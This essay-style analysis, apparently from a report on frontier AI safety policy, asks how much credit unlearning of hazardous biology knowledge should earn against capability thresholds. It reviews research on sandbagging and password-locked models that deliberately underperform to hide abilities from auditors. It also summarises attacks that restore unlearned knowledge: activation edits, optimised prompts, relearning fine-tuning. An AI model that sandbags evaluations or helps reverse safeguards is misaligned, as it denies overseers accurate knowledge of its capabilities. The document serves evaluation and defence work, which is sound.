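If unlearning counts only at the second stage, the developer needs a way to measure what it contributes there. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one. It divides safeguards into those that restrict access to a capability, such as refusals and monitoring, and those that shape the capability itself, such as unlearning and careful selection of training data. In its example, tests have already shown that the model gives meaningful help without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is unable to do harm. The developer has to argue instead that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable, unprotected model.

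Their worked example relies on refusals, classifiers and account bans, but the procedure would also work for unlearning. The developer draws up a representative set of harmful requests and pays a red team (testers who act as attackers) to try to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer then plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours a tester spends, and uses the curve to estimate whether a novice (someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) would put in the hours needed.

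In the invented case, the 72-point model's answers would set the standard for full helpfulness, and the company would measure how long testers need to get equally good answers from the 35-point model. If skilled testers spent months and got very little, the company could claim a large reduction in risk while leaving the capability rating at 72. The no-credit position therefore still gives unlearning some value, but the company has to demonstrate that value against people trying to defeat the unlearning.

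Clymer and colleagues designed the procedure for assistants that people reach through an interface, so their red team submits prompts. This would not show what someone could do by fine-tuning stolen weights. That gap matters for unlearning, and the company would need a separate test to cover it.

### The original weights

Unlearning produces a second set of weights and leaves the first intact unless someone deletes it. A company has good reasons to keep the original, such as building later models from it or offering it to approved virologists, as Li and colleagues proposed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a similar arrangement for vetted users. The company may then be running the original 72-point model on its servers every day.

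Supporters of the no-credit position say that security duties should depend on the original model's weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's rules covered storing a model as well as deploying it. A model below the thresholds needed security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. One above the lower biological threshold needed strong protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, among others. If Anthropic could not provide this, even through interim measures, it would delete the weights. Releasing an unlearned copy would not have changed these duties for the original.

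Version 3.4 is less clear on this point. It requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only if it is in use and could pose markedly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A stored pre-unlearning copy that is dangerous only because of its biological knowledge does not obviously fall into either group, though the recommended argument about theft would still be relevant to it.

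This is a good argument for guarding the original, but it doesn't show that the released copy should be rated 72. A defender of full credit can rate the two copies separately, as OpenAI in effect did in 2023. The argument is stronger where a framework gives all versions of a model one rating. That rating has to be the higher of the two, or the company would under-protect the weights that hold the knowledge.

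Theft may also be a lesser danger for the threshold in the invented case. In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic noted that the lower biological threshold concerns large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a widely usable jailbreak than through theft. Google DeepMind similarly expects that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be among the more capable thieves. How well the released copy resists prompting matters most against these actors.

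### Unlearning against the test

A developer usually knows what its threshold tests contain, and it chooses what the model unlearns. If it targets the kinds of questions that are on the tests, unlearning can lower the score more than it lowers the danger.

Suppose that the biology test in the invented case covers a tenth of the topics that would matter to someone building a weapon, and the engineers aim their unlearning at the tested topics. The score on those topics drops from 72 to 35, while the model's knowledge of the other nine tenths stays unchanged. On a test covering everything, the model would score about 68 (a tenth of 35 plus nine tenths of 72), well above the threshold of 60. To bring that score below 60, the unlearning would also have to lower the score on the untested topics by more than nine points.

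Real unlearning usually spreads to neighbouring subjects, so the gap would probably be smaller than this. But what engineers unlearn does overlap with what testers ask. Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from the papers used to write their test questions. Testers could reduce the problem by withholding some questions from the engineers.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Engineers who try twenty versions of an unlearning method and keep the one with the lowest score partly select for quirks that affect the test and little else. A company may also badly want a low score. Under the old version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, finding that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds could have obliged the company to pause or slow its work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the recent rewrite of the policy, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's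 systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account supports the worry about incentives, but it also counts somewhat against a strict rule. Refusing credit for unlearning removes one way to get a convenient rating, but the company would still be under pressure to get one and could be tempted to interpret the original tests generously. His remedy was to make the consequences of crossing a threshold less drastic, so that staff could report honestly more easily.

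### Models made to fail the test

Research on sandbagging shows how far a model's score can fall while its knowledge stays in place. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, who developed the idea of sandbagging on capability tests in 2024. They instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it readily answered under control instructions, which showed that a model could underperform selectively on dangerous material. But the cause was an instruction in the prompt, which a tester who controls the prompt can remove.

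In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how much of the lost performance different kinds of fine-tuning could recover without the password. They cited Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions, as an example of a company concealing what its product did.

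The most demanding test so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI Security Institute. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a large open-weight model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. The other three kept their normal ability but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which were which by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

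Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was hiding something. Detectors that read a model's activations also work differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

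Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake if shallow unlearning hides a dangerous capability instead of removing it. They did not test unlearned models, and they warn that password-locked ones may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. Even so, one of their negative results is relevant to testing unlearned models. Training the models to refuse less did not restore their performance, nor did training them on tests where they had not been underperforming. The minimum that Anthropic required in 2025 was fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals, so a tester who did only that might have accepted the low score.

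The only reliable way to know what the password-locked models could do was to supply the password. An unlearned model has no password, but its score from before unlearning gives the tester similar information. This is a strong reason to record the original score of 72 and show it to whoever decides the rating, even if the framework gives some credit for unlearning.

### Whether the argument proves too much

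Critics can reply that any model can be taught something dangerous. With enough data and computing power, someone could take a model that has never seen any virology and scores 35 and train it until it passed 60. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that very large fine-tuning runs teach models new capabilities. If the possibility of further training is enough reason to disregard a low score, every model counts as above every threshold, and the thresholds no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

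This defeats any version of the position that sets no limit on the training. Anthropic's 2025 rule did set a limit, since testers had to consider only the resources of a realistic attacker. Within that limit, a model that never learned virology might stay below 60, while one whose unlearning could be reversed with a few examples would not. But if restoring the knowledge took as much effort as teaching it from scratch, the unlearned model would do as well under the rule as the one that never learned, and the developer would have to rate both below the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets this equal effort as the gold standard for removing a capability. The paper also notes that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation, so the limit would be open to dispute.

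A supporter could argue from the model's history instead of from future training. The company measured 72 on this model, and no one has measured such a score on the model that never learned the hazardous knowledge. That is a good reason to be suspicious and to make the company prove that the knowledge is gone. But a permanent rule based on history would give different ratings to two models that offer the same help and are equally hard to retrain.

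Google DeepMind's researchers class data filtering with unlearning as capability suppression, and they want models tested without suppression. But a filtered model has no unfiltered version to test. To follow the advice literally, the developer would have to train a second, more dangerous model just to rate the first. In practice, it would test the filtered model as it stands. The filtered model would then get credit for its missing knowledge while an unlearned model would not, which is the unequal treatment that defenders of full credit object to.

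The reply therefore refutes a rule that denies the released model credit whatever the evidence, but not a weaker rule that keeps the rating at 72 until the company shows that the knowledge would be hard to restore. The reply does not apply to the original weights, which contain the knowledge without further training.

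## The case for credit that depends on the cost of recovery

Enough further training can make almost any model dangerous, so a low score is reassuring only about people who cannot afford that training. Under the middle position, a developer earns credit for unlearning against particular attackers with a particular kind of access to the model, and the credit covers more attackers as recovery becomes more expensive. In the invented case, the 35-point model might count as below the threshold for customers who can only type prompts, but above it for a criminal group with a copy of the weights.

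### The rule

Let *T* be the threshold (60 points in the invented case) and *S*(*m*) the score the model reaches after an attacker uses method *m*, which could be a clever prompt or a fine-tuning run. The recovery cost *R* is the cost of the cheapest method that works:

$$R = \min_{m}\ \text{cost}(m) \quad \text{such that} \quad S(m) \ge T$$

Attackers can use only the methods their access allows, so the same model has a different *R* for each kind of access. The cost includes data, computing and skilled work as well as money. Let *B* be the budget of the strongest attacker the threshold should stop, counted in the same way. Credit requires

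$$R > B$$

The developer may use the lower score only if no attacker in scope has the resources to bring the model back to the threshold.

The rule treats a filtered model and an unlearned one alike, since credit depends only on the cost of raising each to 60 points. The stored 72-point copy gets no credit because it needs no recovery.

Choosing *B* is hard because the person who restores the knowledge may not be the person who uses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, divides attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data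 and computing comparable to an AI company's. Tse and colleagues warn that one of the stronger groups can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

People already remove refusals from open-weight models and share the results. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Restoring unlearned knowledge may take more work than removing refusals, but once one group has done it and shared the model, nobody else has to. For published weights, the recovery budget *B* should therefore be that of the strongest group that might share its work, even where the threshold concerns help for novices.

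### What other models already offer

An attacker can also start from a different model. Let *A* be the cost of reaching the same capability from the best alternative that anyone can download. If *A* is below *R*, an attacker who cares only about cost will choose the alternative, and the unlearned model adds little to what that attacker can do. Comparing *R* with *A* addresses *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what already exists, while comparing *R* with *B* addresses what people could do with the model itself.

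The second comparison matters only when *R* is within the attacker's budget, since otherwise the model already qualifies for credit. Suppose a professional team could restore the invented model for $50,000 but get the same help from an existing open model for $5,000. Withholding the unlearned model would hardly hinder that team but would deprive researchers and defenders of something useful. Tse and colleagues partly accept this reasoning. They regard the added risk as minimal if a model reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and they would allow lighter testing of models well below the frontier.

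Critics object to basing credit on marginal risk because it can justify a series of releases that each add little risk but together add a lot. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly better than the last one published. OpenAI gives this warning in its own study of gpt-oss and recommends also considering absolute risk, in case successive releases push open models to High or Critical without any clear jump.

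A low *A* is also no evidence that unlearning worked. If a rival publishes a dangerous model tomorrow, *A* drops for everyone, but the 35-point model is no harder to restore than it is today. OpenAI's definition of High avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with the tools of 2021, so later releases don't change the baseline. The critics seem right about the rating. Marginal risk may be a good reason to release a model, but a developer that relies on it should say that the model is above the threshold and explain why release adds little danger.

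### Four kinds of access

| Access | What an attacker can change | What credit could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | The prompts, including any documents pasted into them, and sometimes the tools the model uses | The served model counts as below the threshold if no affordable amount of prompting restores the capability |
| Fine-tuning hosted by the developer | The weights of a copy on the developer's servers, within the limits of the service | The same, provided the capability stays out of reach after any training the service allows |
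| Stolen weights | The weights and all the software around them, with no monitoring | The developer may protect this copy less strictly if recovery would cost more than the strongest likely thief could spend |
| Published weights | The same as for stolen weights, but anyone can do it and share the result | The model counts as below the threshold if recovery stays beyond every group likely to attempt it for as long as copies circulate |

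People who can use a model only through its interface have the fewest ways to recover unlearned knowledge, but an attacker among them could still paste in a scientific paper and ask for help applying it. A tester who checks only whether the model has forgotten specific facts would miss this attack.

Hosted fine-tuning services vary widely. Some accept a file of examples and return a trained copy. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers use their own data and write their own training procedures. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that such access allows more misuse than prompting but less than publishing the weights, because the provider can monitor customers, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. A developer can also repeat the unlearning on each customer's copy, as Li and colleagues proposed. *R* for this row therefore depends partly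 on how the service works, and a developer that loosens the service's restrictions needs a new estimate.

A thief has to steal the model as well as retrain it, which raises *R*. But a thief who gets into the company's servers may find the 72-point copy next to the 35-point one, and then no retraining is needed. Anthropic's 2025 rules required testers to assume that theft was possible. If the weights are published, an attacker doesn't need to steal them, and the developer cannot count on the attacker getting caught, running short of time or working alone.

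### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues published in August 2025, comes close to applying this rule. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data, roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It had not used unlearning, but the question was still how far an attacker could raise the model's capabilities. The researchers fixed a budget, *B*, and looked for the highest score they could reach within it, rather than searching for *R*. If that score is below the threshold, *R* must be greater than *B*, although the test does not show by how much.

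OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then took the attacker's role and applied its own best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and added public question sets, data from human experts and laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. They included the protocols because in early experiments the model had trailed experts most at finding such mistakes.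 For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

They compared the result with OpenAI's o3 and three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. The table gives the results of the four main biology tests, with the expert scores OpenAI used as baselines.

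| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical facts known mainly to people in the field | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
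| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

Part of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before the extra training.

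Training hardly helped with hacking. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

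### How the results informed release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the release decision in terms close to the two comparisons above. OpenAI first confirmed that the ordinary model did not reach its indicative thresholds. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology or hacking, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model to that level. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it would not, because existing open models came close to matching it. The company published the weights on August 5, 2025.

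OpenAI's answer to the second question was, if anything, cautious, because it did not fine-tune the other open models and so probably understated what an attacker could get from them. Its first answer is more open to doubt. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. One urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. Outsiders therefore know the attacker's approximate budget and the scores, but not the value of *T* that the scores had to stay under.

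OpenAI used o3 in place of that missing figure, arguing that a model weaker than o3 must also be below High. But METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model that roughly matches o3 on several tests may be only slightly below that threshold.

For unlearning, a more specific gap in the study is that the researchers did not train the model on the documents they had filtered out. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further, though they had some evidence that it would not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests relative to its general ability. That comparison cannot replace a relearning attack, since training on the removed material is the obvious way to restore an unlearned model. A developer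 that copied OpenAI's procedure would have to add this training.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Thinking Machines ran a narrower study before it released Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no help beyond what existing open models gave, but reported no scores. Because the models were not at the frontier, the company based its decision mainly on marginal risk. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

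This study assumes an attacker who removes refusals but does not try to add skills, a much weaker attacker than the one OpenAI assumes. That may be a fair test of a model whose main protection is refusal, but Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments suggest it would be a poor test of an unlearned model, because training their models to refuse less did not bring back the hidden ability.

Tse and colleagues recommend an approach closer to OpenAI's. They want developers to rate open-weight models by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and they consider this kind of worst-case testing necessary before release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an interface, and finally as published weights after completing its safety evaluations.

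Other work from 2026 bears on *A* rather than *R*. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking when the institute tested it, matched closed models released four to seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. TechInformed reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

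If a closed model crosses a hacking threshold today, *A* could thus fall within a year to little more than the cost of running a downloaded model, though the institute warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the largest recent advances. Marginal risk is a poor test of unlearning, because a developer that relies on it would see its case get stronger every few months without doing anything to its own model.

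### Attacks that nobody has found yet

The rule defines *R* as the cost of the cheapest method that works, but testers can only report the cheapest one they have found. A cheaper attack may exist, so their figure is an upper limit on *R*, but granting credit requires a lower limit. A test like OpenAI's has the same weakness, because a score that stayed below the threshold may only show that the researchers trained the model badly. Tse and colleagues add that evaluation methods can make such defences look more durable than they are.

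This is probably the most serious objection to the middle position, though it also applies to full credit. A developer can respond by requiring *R* to exceed *B* by a wide margin, and by having people with no stake in the result search for cheaper attacks. Tse and colleagues suggest setting lower thresholds for open-weight models, which is another way to leave a margin. These measures don't prove that no cheap attack exists, and the case for credit is weak where independent testers have barely tried to find one.

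### Costs that fall after the rating

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date, because computing gets cheaper and expertise becomes easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses Evo 2, an open biology model whose developers excluded from its training data the genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 such viruses partly restored the missing capability. This kind of work used to require experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are reducing how much is needed. *R* can therefore fall for a novice even if the price of computing stays the same.

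Suppose *R* halves every *h* years while *B* stays fixed. The credit then runs out after

$$t = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{B}\right)$$

years. If recovery costs eight times the attacker's budget today and halves every year, the developer has three years. Real costs will not fall this smoothly, and one clever attack could remove the whole margin overnight. The formula does show that credit should have an expiry date, and that even a large margin buys only a limited time.

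The developer of a closed model can manage this by repeating the tests and, if *R* has fallen too far, adding classifiers, restricting fine-tuning or withdrawing the model. It loses these options once it publishes the weights, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open release irreversible. *R* then has to stay above *B* for as long as the model could be useful to an attacker, and no test at release can establish that it will. Releasing in stages helps if one stage includes hosted fine-tuning, because the developer can see what hazardous knowledge customers manage to restore. A stage with only prompt access would reveal little about what retraining could restore.

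Supporters of open release can reply that by the time someone can cheaply restore a 2026 model, better ones will probably be free to download. This may well be true, but it is the marginal-risk argument again, which assumes that other developers will have released something at least as dangerous. If they all withhold such models, or if their own unlearning proves durable, the old model could become the attacker's best option.

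### Budgets that nobody has measured

*B* is also uncertain. OpenAI chose a seven-figure computing budget, while Clymer and colleagues' worked example assumes a novice with less than $30,000. Both figures are judgements, because nobody can survey potential attackers. METR notes that OpenAI's choice left out some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes the weights for others to build on. An attacker would not need a large budget in that case.

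The budget's limits can be hard to justify even if one accepts the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments, so the imagined attacker probably still could not have built the model. But the attacker is limited mostly by expertise, which is harder to measure than money.

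The guess at *B* decides the rating only when *R* is neither very low nor very high. A model fails under any reasonable budget if someone can restore the removed knowledge for a few hundred dollars, and it passes under most budgets if restoring that knowledge costs nearly as much as training a new model. Between these extremes, a developer could choose *B* after seeing the results so that its model passes. Publishing the budget before testing would prevent that, though it would not make the guess more accurate.

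## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only hidden

How hard it is to restore unlearned knowledge depends largely on whether unlearning removed it or only suppressed it, a distinction that Siddiqui and colleagues draw. An attacker has to reteach removed knowledge from material that contains the missing facts, but can recover suppressed knowledge just by undoing whatever blocks it. Most experiments since 2024 suggest that the knowledge is suppressed, although some provide much stronger evidence than others.

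### Why a low score fits both

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with an example about the World Health Organization, whose founding year is 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, and a model that learned from that world's texts. If unlearning removes the date from both models, their weights should differ only by the random variation of any training run, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols, let *Y* be the true answer, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning process. Removal then means

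$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Developers can't train a counterfactual model, so they test the existing one with questions. In the hypothetical case, the score of 35 is consistent with the knowledge having been either removed or suppressed.

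Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) show in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that direct questions reveal little about whether unlearned knowledge is gone. They applied several methods to Llama-3-8B, a small open model that scored 69.1% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. It scored 25.0% after RMU, which steers activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and 26.1% after SimNPO, which trains a model to give a low probability to the text it should forget. The researchers then tried three kinds of prompt-based attack and kept the highest score for each model. The RMU model's score rose only to 28.1%, while the SimNPO model's rose to 60.1%.

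A model can also score near chance because it has stopped answering meaningfully. When Diamant and colleagues placed worked examples from the same test before the biology questions, Llama-3-8B scored about 24.7% after each of four unlearning methods. Random guessing would have produced more varied scores. The models were probably giving the same letter to every question, in which case their scores don't show what their weights contain.

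Because models start from different scores, it helps to measure an attack by the share of the lost score it brings back:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{attack}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

This recovered fraction is 79% for the SimNPO model and 7% for the RMU model. A model can cross a threshold well before it recovers fully. In the hypothetical case, unlearning removed 37 points, and an attacker who regains 25 of them (68%) brings the model back to 60.

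### Four families of recovery method

Some attackers change only the question, by rephrasing it, putting it inside a role-play or having a second model search for wording that works. A model that no longer has the knowledge should resist these attacks, but testers have to make sure the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack because its prompts kept giving the model clues.

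Other methods, such as linear probes and the logit lens, read the model's activations. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer directly into words, as if that layer were the last. If a tester finds the right answers this way, that is good evidence that the model still holds them. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the weights may contain knowledge that never appears in the activations while the suppression is working.

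A third group of methods edits or compresses the model, for example by deleting a small set of weights, cancelling a pattern in the activations, or storing every weight with fewer digits. These changes are too crude to teach a model hundreds of facts about pathogens, so if its score recovers, most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

Fine-tuning is usually the strongest method for recovering unlearned knowledge, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it can teach the model new knowledge as well as uncover hidden knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that, in tests on fictional biographies, relearning was substantially more aggressive than attacks through prompts.

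### Attacks on RMU in 2024

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried all four families on the small open model Zephyr-7B. They took the copy that RMU's developers had published and made two more. They trained one with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which makes answers from the forget set less likely than they were in the original model. They gave the other ordinary refusal training, limited to the same hazardous topics, to compare unlearning with the protection it was supposed to improve on.

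The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives each protected model's score in percent, with the recovered fraction in brackets.

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading activations with the logit lens | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Optimised text in front of the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
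| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Cancelling a direction in the activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |

RMU did best against the logit lens and worst against almost everything else. To cancel a direction, the researchers calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, then removed it while the model was running. This restored the whole biology score without changing any weights. One direction per layer seems unlikely to hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so the result is very strong evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than erasing it. This also explains why the probe that Li and colleagues used in 2024 found so little, since it examined only the activations and RMU had hidden the knowledge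 from them.

Li and colleagues had also reported that an automated search for a jailbreak produced gibberish. Łucki and colleagues made two main changes to the search. They put the optimised text before the question rather than after it, to stop the model from recognising a hazardous topic, and gave more weight to the early part of the prompt. They tuned the text on six questions and found prefixes that worked across the test. They needed the model's weights to find these prefixes, which a customer typing prompts would not have.

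Fine-tuning could recover the knowledge without hazardous text. Ten examples from the retain set, which contains general biology, brought the RMU model to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%. A thousand restored all three models completely. The researchers call these examples unrelated because the set excludes the hazardous material, but they are still about biology.

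RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training by every method except the logit lens, which weakens the claim that unlearning belongs in a different category when deciding credit. NPO was harder to reverse than refusal training by all five methods in the table, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points, and half its lost biology score came back after five examples. Łucki and colleagues also mention a study by Che and colleagues, who ran ready-made attacks on eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU. All eight were vulnerable to some degree, so the problem is wider than one method.

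Compression can undo unlearning even without an attacker. Developers often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the company then rounds it to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. Developers who want to protect a model's general ability have a reason to keep unlearning's changes small, so rounding could plausibly erase many of them. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that unlearning may fail under quantization. If a company tests the full model but serves a compressed one, its results might therefore not apply to the model its customers use.

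### Relearning from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (June 2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore unlearned knowledge by retraining a model on text that did not contain it. They began with harmless subjects. In one test, they trained Phi-1.5, a small model, to forget ten fictional authors. They then chose one book by each author, retrained the model on parts of the forgotten material that never mentioned those books, and asked it for the titles. In another test, they made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels, retrained it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and asked it questions whose answer was Hermione Granger.

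After light unlearning, the missing names came back in more than 70% of attempts in both tests. Heavier unlearning made them harder to recover. Longer retraining did not always help the attacker, and in the test with fictional authors, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They picked 15 WMDP questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They checked that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. The models then wrote answers to 70 questions without seeing the options, and GPT-4 scored the answers. On one question about influenza, Zephyr-7B's answer scored 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after retraining on two public articles.

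In that example, GPT-4 scored how relevant the answer was, and a relevant answer can be wrong. Articles on influenza may also help a model work out something they don't state. The Hermione test avoids this second problem, since nobody could deduce her name from passages that omit it.

Attackers may be able to recover unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning a model on harmless text about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared topic plays only a limited part in this recovery and that similar sentence structure matters more. A company that screens its fine-tuning service for biology might therefore miss a file of harmless questions and answers written in the same style as the forget set.

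### Separating recovery from new teaching

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment so that retraining could not teach the model the answers it was tested on. They made the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on the first fact restores the second, the second must still have been in the model's weights after unlearning.

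They built four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- academic questions from MMLU, grouped into categories with little in common
- biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP
- randomly generated birthdays for randomly generated names

The WMDP questions needed the most preparation because many repeated the same fact or tested a skill. The researchers filtered them aggressively, leaving 785 of the 3,260. They divided these into five parts of 157, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that a method could not pass just by impairing the model's answers in one format.

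Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep.

RMU and gradient difference lowered the scores considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. Retraining then brought all the scores back close to the original level on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its main training run. Deeb and Roger report recovery of at least 88%, but unlike the fraction above, their figure is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. This makes recovery look larger, because a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of the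 questions right.

In the invented case, if the original model still scored 72 after retraining, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 63. It would have regained only 77% of the points it lost, but its score would be above the threshold.

In their test on historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered the unlearned dates. A developer therefore can't cite heavy damage to a model's other knowledge as proof that the targeted knowledge is gone.

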